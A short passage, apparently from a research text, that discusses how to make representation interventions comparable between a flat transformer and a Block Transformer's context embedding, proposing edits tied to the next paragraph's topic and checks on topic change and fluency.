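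Making the interventions equivalent is harder, because a flat model can recover the original information from earlier tokens. A fairer comparison would change the part of the representation linked to a property, such as the next paragraph's topic, at every earlier position in the flat model and in the Block Transformer's single context embedding. Researchers could then check whether the topic changes equally often in both models and whether the rest of the text stays equally fluent.
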